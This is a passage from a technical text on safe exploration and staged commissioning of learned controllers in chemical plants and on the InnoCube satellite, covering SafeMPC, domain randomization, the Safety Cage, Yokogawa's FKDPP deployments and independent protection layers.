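where $Y$ holds the $N$ recorded outputs and $X$ the earlier outputs and commands from which the model predicts them. The second term adds up the sizes of all corrections. It favours changing few coefficients, which keeps the fit from following the noise. To choose $\lambda$, they fit the correction to the records of one target change, test it on those of another, and then swap the two.

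In a simulated pilot-scale distillation column with two inputs and two outputs, Kono and Koizumi showed that this method could correct a wrong gain or a wrong delay without any test signal. They acknowledge that it may correct only part of a model, since the effect of an input that never moves cannot be estimated from the data. The method also assumes a stable, linear process, so it suits a distillation column better than a reactor close to runaway.

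### A safety function and a backup policy

In the procedures so far, an engineer judges each test. A learning controller that chooses its own tests needs a rule for judging them. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues wrote such a rule for industrial plants at Siemens in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a threshold that represents damage. A state is supercritical, and therefore outside the recoverable set, if no policy starting from it is guaranteed to avoid a fatal transition. A state is critical if it is recoverable but at least one available command would cause a fatal transition or lead to a supercritical state.

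The method has three parts. A backup policy leads the system from a critical state back to a safe, known region. A plant's existing controller can serve as the backup policy if it is safe. A safety function estimates, for each command, the lowest reward that would follow if the controller issued that command and then handed over to the backup policy. The learner tries only commands for which this estimate stays above the threshold. Finally, the learner explores in levels, trying every apparently safe command in states near the start before moving further out.

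If there is no suitable controller, Hans and colleagues learn a backup policy from recorded data. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, in which many good steps can outweigh one disaster. They instead rate a command $u$ in state $x$ by the worst reward still to come:

$$Q_{\min}(x,u)=\min_{x'}\ \min\Big[r(x,u,x'),\ \max_{u'}Q_{\min}(x',u')\Big]$$

where $x'$ is a possible next state and $r$ the reward for reaching it.

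They tested the method on a simulated gas turbine with two state variables, the fuel setting $F$ and a "humming" $h$ in the combustion chamber that can damage the turbine. The controller can change the fuel by 0.05 per step, and the humming follows

$$h_{k+1}=\max\big(2F_{k+1}h_k,\ F_{k+1}/5\big)$$

so it tends to grow whenever $F$ is above 0.5. This makes some dangerous states look excellent. At $F=0.9$ and $h=0.8$ the reward is 3.2, while the best policy averages only 1.166. But even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step from there, the humming reaches 7.8 on the seventh step, when the limit is about 7.5. The turbine was already beyond recovery while its reward was high.

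Hans and colleagues ran two experiments, one with a simple hand-written backup policy and one with a backup policy learned from 324 recorded transitions. Neither run had a fatal transition, and the data from both were enough to learn the best policy. The learned backup policy was less effective, so the safety function rejected more commands and the second run explored a smaller area. A better backup policy therefore also lets the learner collect data from a larger area.

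The method offers no guarantee when the safety function is an estimate. In these tests, the function was a quadratic fit to past data. Hans and colleagues left the error in that fit, systems with many variables, and trials on a real plant to future work.

### A way back at every step

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, replace the learned safety function with a calculation. Their controller, SafeMPC, issues a command only if it can also plan a return to a safe set that allows for the uncertainty in its model. They write the real system as

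$$x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k)+e(x_k,u_k)$$

where $f$ is the prediction model and $e$ its unknown error, and they learn $e$ with a Gaussian process. This is a statistical method that gives both an estimate of the error and a standard deviation for every combination of state and command, $z=(x,u)$:

$$\mu(z)=k(z)^\top(K+\lambda^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma^2(z)=k(z,z)-k(z)^\top(K+\lambda^2I)^{-1}k(z)$$

Here $y$ lists the errors measured so far and $\lambda$ is the measurement noise. The function $k(z,z')$ measures how similar the engineer expects the errors at $z$ and $z'$ to be. $K$ contains its value for every pair of recorded points, and $k(z)$ contains its value for $z$ paired with each recorded point.

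Suppose the engineer assumes that errors have a standard deviation of 1 K and stay similar over about 2 K of coolant temperature, then measures an error of 0.5 K at 332 K with negligible noise. With a bell-shaped similarity function, the estimated error at 333 K is 0.44 ± 0.47 K. At 338 K it is 0.01 ± 1.00 K, so the measurement provides almost no information about the error there. The uncertainty at 338 K never exceeds the assumed 1 K, even if a violent reaction begins at that temperature.

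SafeMPC initially needs a model $f$, a backup controller with a safe set from which it satisfies every constraint, and a factor $\beta$ such that the true error lies within $\beta\sigma$ of the estimate throughout operation with probability $1-\delta$. At each step, it calculates a tube around the planned path, wider where the Gaussian process has more uncertainty. As in the predictive safety filter, the whole tube must satisfy the constraints and end in the safe set, and the controller falls back on its previous plan if it finds no new one. Koller and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the system satisfies its constraints throughout operation with probability at least $1-\delta$.

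To explore, the controller picks the command with the most uncertain outcome among those from which it can still return to the safe set. Koller and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum with return plans of one to five steps. Four-step plans gave the most information. One-step plans kept the pendulum close to the safe set, so it soon stopped learning, while five-step plans accumulated so much uncertainty that few qualified.

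In a second test, a simulated cart had to carry an upright pole towards the end of a rail without dropping it or running off. The comparison controller used chance constraints and had no return plan. Each setting had 48 runs.

| Steps planned ahead for performance | Failed runs without a return plan | Failed runs with SafeMPC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 15 | 9 | 0 |

With 15 steps, SafeMPC performed almost as well as the other controller did in its successful runs, but it was much slower to reach the target with 5 or 10 steps.

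These results are encouraging but weaker than the theorem. Forty-eight runs without a failure show only that the chance of failure is below about 6% per run. The experiments also fixed $\beta$ at 2, although the theory can require larger values. Koller and colleagues designed the backup controller with the true equations of the simulated system, which an engineer at a real plant does not have.

Unlike the predictive safety filter, SafeMPC plans for safety and performance together. Koller and colleagues show why this can matter with a system at position 0 that can stay or move one place left or right. Moving left earns the most but is unsafe, while moving right is safe but earns less. A filter that replaces the proposed move left with the nearest safe command keeps the system at 0 forever.

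### Learning in one continuous run

Many exploration algorithms restart the system after each trial, which an engineer can't do with a half-finished batch or a satellite in orbit. Prajapat and colleagues' method learns unknown dynamics in a single run without restarts. The controller keeps a set of models that fit the data so far. It chooses a plan that is safe under all of them and that, under at least one, passes through a state where the models' predictions differ widely. The system then either follows that model's prediction and provides data from the uncertain state, or deviates from it and shows where the model was wrong.

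The engineer has to supply a safe set, a bound on the noise and a bound on how complicated the unknown dynamics are. The controller must also be able to steer between any two states in the safe set under every model not yet ruled out. With high probability, the method then satisfies every constraint and finishes in a limited number of rounds. The final model is accurate enough to plan any safe manoeuvre that the controller could reach by gradually extending manoeuvres already known to be safe. The method may never find a second safe operating region if every route there passes through states it cannot show to be safe.

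The limit on the number of rounds can be very large, and halving the permitted model error at least quadruples that limit. Errors also grow along the plan if the system amplifies small differences, as a reactor does near its unstable crossing. If each step increases a difference by 10%, equal errors at each of 17 steps add up to 41 times a single error. If each step increases it by 50%, they add up to almost 2,000 times a single error.

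A second version, SageDynX, explores only as much as its task requires, stopping when the performance it can guarantee is close to the best that any remaining model allows. Prajapat and colleagues tested it on a simulated drone with six state variables and a simulated racing car with four. Relative to a controller that knew the true dynamics, SageDynX's accumulated tracking error was about a tenth that of two alternatives, one that never learned and one that explored first and pursued the task afterwards.

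### Where safe exploration has to stop

Yang and colleagues argue that safe exploration ends at an equilibrium. More data make the model less uncertain, which enlarges the region that is provably safe, and more data can then be collected in the larger region. At the equilibrium, neither the model nor the region can improve the other any further. Their algorithm, SEE, alternates between improving the model and enlarging the region until it reaches this point.

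To learn about commands it has not tried, SEE relies on a limit $L$ on how much the outcome can change per unit change in the state or command. Suppose $L$ is 2 and a reactor with coolant at 332 K goes to 336 K in the next step. From the same starting state with coolant at 333 K, the reactor must go to between 334 and 338 K, so SEE can discard predictions outside that range.

In three small simulated tasks, SEE never violated a constraint and found 100%, about 52% and about 96% of the largest possible safe region. But the first result depended heavily on the value used for $L$. The true value was 1.73. SEE still found the whole region with 1.90, but only about 1% of it with 2.00, which is 16% too high. Too low a value is worse, because SEE may then discard the true outcome and treat a dangerous command as safe. It is therefore safer for an engineer who doesn't know $L$ to start high, even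 though exploration may then stop almost at once. Yang and colleagues suggest lowering the estimate gradually, but never below the true value, which is difficult to ensure when the true value is unknown.

### Starting from a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a complete policy that is safe but performs poorly. For a plant this could be the existing controller. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy act as long as

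$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q(x_t,u_t)<d$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost of the run so far, $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the new policy issues command $u_t$ and the cautious policy takes over afterwards, and $d$ is the permitted total. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over at once. As the model improves, the estimate becomes less pessimistic and the new policy can act for longer.

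SOOPER stayed within its cost limit in all the simulated tasks and, unusually for this field, on real hardware. The hardware was a remote-controlled racing car that received 60 commands a second and had to drive past three tyres to a target. In five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled its initial reward. The guarantee covers only the expected cost of a run, which has the weaknesses described earlier for toxic releases and other irreversible events. It also assumes that the system is reset before each run. Wendl and colleagues list constraints on individual states and learning without resets as open problems.

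In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) have the stricter aim of learning without visiting any unsafe state. They collect data only with a policy that they assume stays within a safe set, such as an existing controller with Gaussian noise added to its commands. The protection depends entirely on this assumption, and they acknowledge that in practice their approach allows a small probability of reaching unsafe states. A plant's engineer would still have to estimate the effect of the noise, as with any other random exploration.

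### From small simulations to a large plant

SafeMPC, SageDynX and SEE have been shown to work on systems with two to six state variables, while a chemical plant may have hundreds. Computing time is part of the reason for this gap. SEE's running time grows with the cube of the number of combinations of state and command. The coarse grid of ten billion states for InnoCube would require on the order of $10^{30}$ operations, and more once the commands are counted. The quadratic safety function of Hans and colleagues needs six coefficients for two variables but 45,451 for 300.

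Faster computers would not solve the shortage of data. Suppose a new state differs from a recorded one by half a similarity length in every variable. With two variables, a standard Gaussian process gives the two states a correlation of 0.78, so the old measurement still helps predict the new state. With 300 variables, the correlation is about $5\times10^{-17}$, and the old measurement does not improve the prediction. The shortage is worse in slow plants. SafeMPC used up to 150 data points in its small tests, and a process that takes a day to settle would take five months to produce 150 settled measurements.

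Physical knowledge can make the problem much smaller. The successful MPC version in the semi-batch study, for example, had to estimate only two numbers. An engineer can similarly apply a safe-exploration method to one vessel or one uncertain quantity instead of the whole plant. But keeping the rest of the model fixed assumes its equations are right, and the engineer must check that a test on one vessel does not upset the next.

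The guarantees also depend on conditions that most plants can't meet. SafeMPC's proof assumes the true state is known, or at least bounded, but the amount of unreacted material in a reactor is often only estimated. A backup controller for a whole plant is also hard to design, because closing the feeds may not be enough, as in the semi-batch study. For now, the engineer's bounded test is the better-supported choice on a live plant. A learning algorithm could still propose the next input to test, while the engineer sets the limits and decides whether to run the test.

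No algorithm of this kind could have safely discovered the second reaction at T2 Laboratories from plant data, so the data had to come from calorimetry. If the engineer had assumed that outcomes change gradually, the algorithm could have chosen a temperature at which the reactor exploded. The engineer could have avoided this by allowing for changes as abrupt as that reaction, but then the algorithm would never have raised the temperature.

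## Training in a simulator and putting the controller into service

Safe-exploration algorithms cannot yet handle a whole plant, so the learning controllers now in service explored in simulators. The last round of training alone for InnoCube's network took a billion steps, which would take nearly 32 years at one command per second.

Training in a simulator brings back the problem of model error, because the simulator is a model. Like optimisation in MPC, training tends to favour strategies that look good only because the model is wrong, and over millions of steps it can exploit simulator errors that nobody knew about.

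An error in the simulator is harder to correct in a trained network than the same error in model predictive control (MPC). An engineer can look up the heat of reaction in an MPC controller's model and change it. In a trained network, the same assumption is spread over thousands of weights, so the engineer has to correct the simulator and train the network again.

### Training over varied parameters

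The usual remedy is to train on many slightly different simulated systems, which engineers call domain randomization. Before each run, the software draws the simulator's parameters $\theta$, such as inertia or heat of reaction, from a distribution $P$ that the engineer has chosen. The learner then looks for the policy with the best average result:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\theta}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{\,t-1}r_t\Big]$$

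One network can control all these systems if its inputs show how the system responds. Djebko and colleagues gave their network the current and previous measurements and the last command. If the satellite has 15% more inertia than expected, a given torque changes its rotation rate by 13% less, and the network can adjust its next command.

They varied each moment of inertia by up to 15%, six times the largest deviation from the design estimate they later found. They also varied the orbit, the starting rotation (by up to 5° per second about each axis) and the error in cancelling the satellite's magnetism (by up to 25%). They measured the gyroscopes' errors on a ground model of the satellite as it warmed up in a vacuum chamber, then made those errors 20% larger for training.

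Because training maximizes the average score across simulated reactors, the policy may perform badly in rare cases. Suppose one simulated reactor in a hundred has weak cooling, and a faster feed gains 1 point in each of the other 99 but loses 50 points in that one. The average gain is 0.49 points, so the learned policy uses the faster feed and overheats the weak reactor. Robust MPC would have accounted for the weak reactor when choosing the feed rate.

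Rare combinations also get little training. InnoCube's last round of training consisted of about ten million simulated manoeuvres. If the software draws three inertias and three magnetic errors evenly from their ranges, all six fall in the worst tenth of their range about once in a million runs. The network would have trained on that combination about ten times.

The largest gap between a simulator and the real system comes from what the simulator leaves out. Varying the heat of reaction by 20% does not add the second reaction, which occurs above 199°C, to the equations, so no amount of randomization over T2's laboratory data would have prepared a policy for it. Djebko and colleagues note that neural networks tend to perform well on cases that fall between their training cases and to fail on cases outside that range.

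### InnoCube in orbit

On 30 October 2025, InnoCube's learned controller turned the satellite for the first time, while the team watched live from the ground. The satellite had to turn about 149° and was already rotating at around 3° per second. It settled in 114 seconds, meaning that all three axes then stayed within 1° of the target for at least 15 seconds. Over the next four and a half minutes, the largest error on any axis was 0.66°.

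This first network had trained without the tightened limits on wheel speed and torque, so the on-board software reduced any commands that exceeded them. The team then trained it further in the simulator with the limits applied, and tested the new version in December on two sets of turns. They also simulated each turn from the same starting attitude and rotation.

| | First manoeuvre | Seven turns, six of them identical | Six different turns |
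|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to settle in orbit | 114 s | 66 s | 87 s |
| Average time to settle in simulation | not reported | 34 s | 50 s |
| Largest error after settling | 0.66° | 0.91° | 0.88° |

The satellite took nearly twice as long to settle in orbit as in the simulator. One cause was the reaction wheels. After the team switched them on, each wheel did not respond to commands for a random time of up to about 20 seconds. Near zero speed, the wheels sometimes stopped responding for several seconds, and the measured speed could jump by more than 150 rpm while the real speed stayed the same. The simulator included none of this behaviour. Djebko and colleagues could have added it after seeing the data but chose not to, because they wanted to test whether the network could cope without further training.

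The controller did cope. On 13 December, for example, the three wheels started one after another while the satellite was rotating at 6.2° per second about its long axis, faster than any starting rate in training. The satellite still settled in 58 seconds.

InnoCube's long delay occurred once, at switch-on, and afterwards the wheels mostly responded normally, whereas the two-step delay that made the reactor's swings grow in the earlier example was permanent. A permanent delay of 20 seconds would have been a much harder test.

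The delay was also harmless because InnoCube may point anywhere. A satellite rotating at 5° per second turns through 100° in 20 seconds without control. If it carried the Sun-sensitive camera from the earlier examples, this rotation could have destroyed the camera before the policy had any influence.

Djebko and colleagues calculated the pointing errors from the same gyroscope readings that the controller used, so the figures measure only how closely the satellite followed its own estimate. They would not reveal a steady gyroscope error like the one in the earlier example.

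The satellite's standard controller came within 1° in only five of 13 comparable manoeuvres. This is weak evidence for using a learned controller instead, because the standard controller's designers had tuned it for a mission that never required accuracy better than 17°, and nobody had retuned it after launch.

### The Safety Cage

The team first listed the ways a faulty controller could endanger the satellite, mainly by spinning it fast enough to strain its flexible antennas, degrade communication and reduce the power from its solar panels. To keep the satellite safe, they then added a software module, the Safety Cage, which enforces fixed limits whatever the network commands.

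The limits on wheel speed and torque restrict how fast the learned controller can spin the satellite. The long-axis wheel can store enough angular momentum to spin the satellite at about 175° per second, but at the permitted 700 rpm it stores only enough for about 24° per second, starting from rest. The Cage also checks telemetry against its limits. If the satellite exceeds 20° per second about any axis, the software switches off the learned controller and stops sending commands, then turns off the wheels after a set time. Only an operator can restart the experiment. Unsupervised sessions could last at most 15 minutes.

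A safety filter changes a dangerous command before it takes effect, while the rotation check reacts only after the satellite has passed its limit. The limit therefore has to be well below the rate that does damage. The team also penalized rates above 10° per second in the second round of training, which gave the policy its own safety margin. The Cage did not intervene in any of the 16 published manoeuvres, which shows with 95% confidence only that it would intervene in fewer than about one manoeuvre in six.

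Switching off is safe on InnoCube because the satellite generates power even while it tumbles. A flat solar panel turning at random faces away from the Sun half the time and averages half its full power the rest of the time, so its overall average is a quarter of full power. InnoCube has panels on all four long sides, which together average as much as one panel pointing straight at the Sun.

On other satellites the same response could end the mission. Suppose all the panels are on one side and produce 100 watts when they face the Sun. A random tumble reduces this to an average of 25 watts in sunlight, or about 17 watts if the Earth's shadow covers a third of the orbit. If the idle satellite needs 20 watts, its battery drains. A satellite may also settle into a steady spin in which its panels get even less sunlight, as Lewis did when it was lost in a flat spin with its arrays edge-on to the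 Sun. Before copying the Safety Cage, an engineer has to calculate the power balance for the worst lasting spin as well as for a random tumble.

Turning off the wheels is also risky, because a wheel passes its angular momentum to the satellite as it slows down. On InnoCube, the wheel-speed limit keeps the resulting spin to about 24° per second about the long axis. Without that limit, a safety shutdown could cause a dangerous spin.

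### Yokogawa's controllers in chemical plants

Switching off a running chemical process is rarely safe, so a learned controller needs an ordinary controller or an operator ready to take over. The best-documented industrial examples use FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), a reinforcement learning algorithm that the Japanese automation company Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

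The first was a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, which purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. The plant, now owned by ENEOS Materials, had failed to automate two of the column's valves with either conventional control or more advanced methods, so operators adjusted them by hand. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes three steps:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the plant, and FKDPP learned a policy in it.
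2. Staff checked and refined the policy, and operators typed its proposed valve settings into the control system themselves.
3. The policy controlled the valves directly.

The third step began with 35 days of continuous operation in January and February 2022. The controller had run for almost a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C, when Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it. Yokogawa reported no problems and said the controller used 40% less steam than manual control to keep the liquid level steady.

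During the first 35 days, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never considered. They have since become comfortable with it. Plant staff now put its reliability at "100%", but one year of operation is too short to establish that. Operators who believe the figure may pay less attention to the next unusual command.

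In 2023 Yokogawa reported that the same policy could stay in use after modifications to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and presented this as evidence of robustness. But it later reported that a new version of the policy had taken over in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown. Unless these were different shutdowns, the evidence that the policy tolerates changes to the plant is weaker than it first appeared.

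The second example, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, involves more dangerous material. Several coordinated FKDPP controllers run the unit that removes acid gases, including toxic hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) describes introducing the controllers in three phases, each extending learned control to more sections of the unit. The company trained the controllers in a simulator, evaluated them, and then connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions stayed available. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*, the plant's interlocks, which block dangerous combinations of commands, remained fully in place.

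Initial results were 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases), about 5% less electricity and far fewer manual interventions. These figures come from the companies themselves, which published them while a detailed evaluation was still under way. Trade publications have repeated them, for example Control Global in *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*. No outside evaluation of either plant seems to have been published.

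Both policies were trained in simulators, so they depend on a model, although the FKDPP algorithm itself finds strategies without predefined models, as Engineer Live says. Neither company has published how much the simulators differed from the plants or how often operators or safety functions had to intervene. The frequency of interventions would be more useful than the energy savings for judging safety.

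Many more plants may soon face these questions. On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system that includes AI functions as standard, according to its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary from Le Fil IA, reports that FKDPP policies now run inside the same field controllers as the ordinary control loops, and that over 30,000 CENTUM systems have been installed since 1975.

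ENEOS Materials would like to use FKDPP in its polymerization plant next, and expects that to be difficult. Polymerization gives off heat, so a control mistake could start a thermal runaway, whereas a mistake with the column's liquid level mainly affects product quality. A good record on the column is therefore little evidence that FKDPP would be safe on a reactor.

### Learning the recipe instead of the commands

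One way to make learning in a reactor safer is to have the learner make fewer and slower decisions. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) let the learner adjust a batch's operating recipe while ordinary feedback controllers issue the commands.

Their simulated semi-batch polymerization reactor follows a recipe with three phases and 14 numbers, including how fast to increase the feed, what temperature to hold, how strongly the temperature controller reacts and when to move to the next phase. The learner chooses the numbers for each phase based on the reactor's state at the start of that phase. One of the reactor's constraints concerns the temperature it would reach without any cooling, which also determines how far a calorimetry test has to go.

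In 50 simulated batches, the recipe-based policies violated no constraints and finished over an hour sooner on average than a fixed recipe tuned by hand. Brandner and Lucia also trained 288 policies that controlled the feed and cooling water directly. Only 58 completed all 50 batches, and the best violated a constraint in 1.54% of the states it visited, or about six times per batch.

With the recipe, the learner makes only 14 choices per batch, while a direct controller that sets three commands every 30 seconds makes 720 in two hours. Even an untrained recipe policy starts from a structure that works. An engineer can also read the recipe's numbers before a phase begins and limit each one to a range that experts consider safe.

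Keeping each variable within its safe range does not guarantee that the combination is safe. A fast feed may be safe with strong cooling, and a low temperature may be safe with a slow feed, but a fast feed at a low temperature lets unreacted material build up. Setting each of 14 variables to the top or bottom of its range gives 16,384 combinations, which an engineer can test in a simulator but not on a plant.

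Even with no violations in fifty batches, violations could still occur in up to 6% of batches. The policies also ran on the same simulated reactor they were trained on, and Brandner and Lucia leave tests on a real reactor to future work. Before that, it would be useful to test the policies with the simulated heat of reaction and cooling changed by 20% after training, as Zhou and Matias did with model predictive control.

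### Protection that does not depend on the controller

Process plants have protection that works whatever the controller does. Alarms alert an operator when action is needed. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and shuts down part of the process when a measurement passes a fixed limit. Relief devices work without electronics.

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, grades each automatic shutdown by how often it may fail when the plant needs it. A shutdown in the lowest grade must fail less than once in 10 demands, in the next less than once in 100, and in the third less than once in 1,000. Unless the ordinary control system also meets the standard, engineers must assume that it will fail dangerously at least once in about 11 years of operation. It is sensible to treat a learned controller the same way, because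 nobody then has to predict how it will fail.

Suppose a controller drives a reactor towards runaway once in ten years. The operator fails to respond to the alarm in time in one case out of 10, the automatic shutdown fails in one out of 100, and so does the relief device. If these failures are independent, the vessel bursts with a frequency of

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.01\times0.01=10^{-6}\ \text{per year}$$

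A learned controller that causes such a demand every month would raise this to about $10^{-4}$, even though the protection works as well as before. Engineers should therefore count how often the controller triggers alarms and shutdowns, including those that end harmlessly.

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities underestimates the risk when one mistake defeats several layers, as happened at T2 Laboratories. If there is a 1% chance that the plant's engineers have misunderstood the reaction in a way that makes both the shutdown limit and the relief device useless, the accident frequency also rises to about $10^{-4}$. Better valves would hardly reduce it.

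Several other dangers can get past these layers:

- A shutdown acts on what its sensors measure. It will miss a hot spot far from the thermometer, or unreacted material building up in a vessel that is still cool.
- Closing the feed may not stop the heating, as in the semi-batch study.
- A relief device can save the vessel by releasing its toxic contents, as at Dalton.
- None of the layers detects slow damage within the limits, such as valve wear.

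InnoCube's Safety Cage would not count as independent protection by these standards. It is a separate module, but it runs within the same attitude control software as the learned controller and relies on the same gyroscopes. That was acceptable for short experiments on a satellite that can safely tumble. In a chemical plant, the safety instrumented system should stay on separate hardware that the learned controller cannot write to. This separation matters more if learned policies share field controllers with the ordinary control loops, because one hardware fault could then disable both the policy and its usual fallback.

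### Commissioning in stages

With the protection in place, an engineer can give the controller authority gradually.

| Stage | What the controller may do | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Propose commands, while an operator or the existing controller decides | Proposals stay within limits, and someone can explain the surprising ones |
| Narrow limits | Send commands within a small band around those of the existing controller | The plant responds as the simulator predicted, and the fallback takes over correctly in every test |
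| Supervised operation | Use the normal operating range for limited periods while someone watches | Clean runs in all the conditions the plant will meet, with a cause found for every intervention |
| Wider limits | Use a larger range, with one limit changed at a time | Physical tests and a new check of the independent protection before each change |

Before the first stage, the engineer freezes the policy, confirms that its exploration noise is off, and uses a simulator to test the exact file that will go into service. The tests should include faults absent from training, such as a stuck valve or a reaction wheel that does not respond to commands for 20 seconds.

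Some companies stay at the first stage. At the chemical maker Arkema, AI only makes recommendations for now, and a person makes the final decision, as an executive explains in Alliancy's *Arkema, Lesaffre et Technip Energies misent sur la donnée* (2026). This is safe, but it is a limited test. If operators follow their own judgment, the controller only receives data on states that their commands produced, so nobody learns how its own small mistakes would add up. Operators can test this by entering the controller's settings by hand, as at Yokkaichi, and they can still refuse a command. No one could do this fast enough for a satellite that needs a command every second, but the learned controller can run in the background there while the standard one steers.

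The engineer can calculate the narrow band the same way as the size of a plant test. In the earlier example, the learned controller could raise the coolant temperature by up to 1.2 K, and the reactor would stay within its limit even if the controller held that command indefinitely. This is also the time to test the fallback by disconnecting a sensor or stopping the controller in the middle of a correction.

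Supervision works only if the supervisor has time to act. An operator may have enough time when a reactor heats slowly, if the alarm comes early, but the InnoCube satellite needed an automatic switch-off as well as people on the ground.

How long supervised operation should last depends on what the engineer wants to show. An engineer who wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of batches need an intervention needs about 300 batches without one, which takes nearly two years at three batches a week. The batches also have to cover the range of weather and raw materials that the plant will operate with. The 35-day trial at Yokkaichi covered only winter, and the full year covered each season once.

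No feasible number of runs can show that toxic releases are rare enough, so engineers have to justify wider limits with calorimetry, structural tests and protection that would work even if the policy took the most dangerous actions the new limits allow. A clean record mainly shows that the controller is useful and doesn't trigger the protection too often.

The controller should return to narrow limits when the policy is replaced, the plant is modified or the raw material changes, because the earlier evidence was about a different system. The previous policy should remain available. ENEOS Materials is developing a new policy for its column and plans to go back to the current one if the new policy doesn't work.
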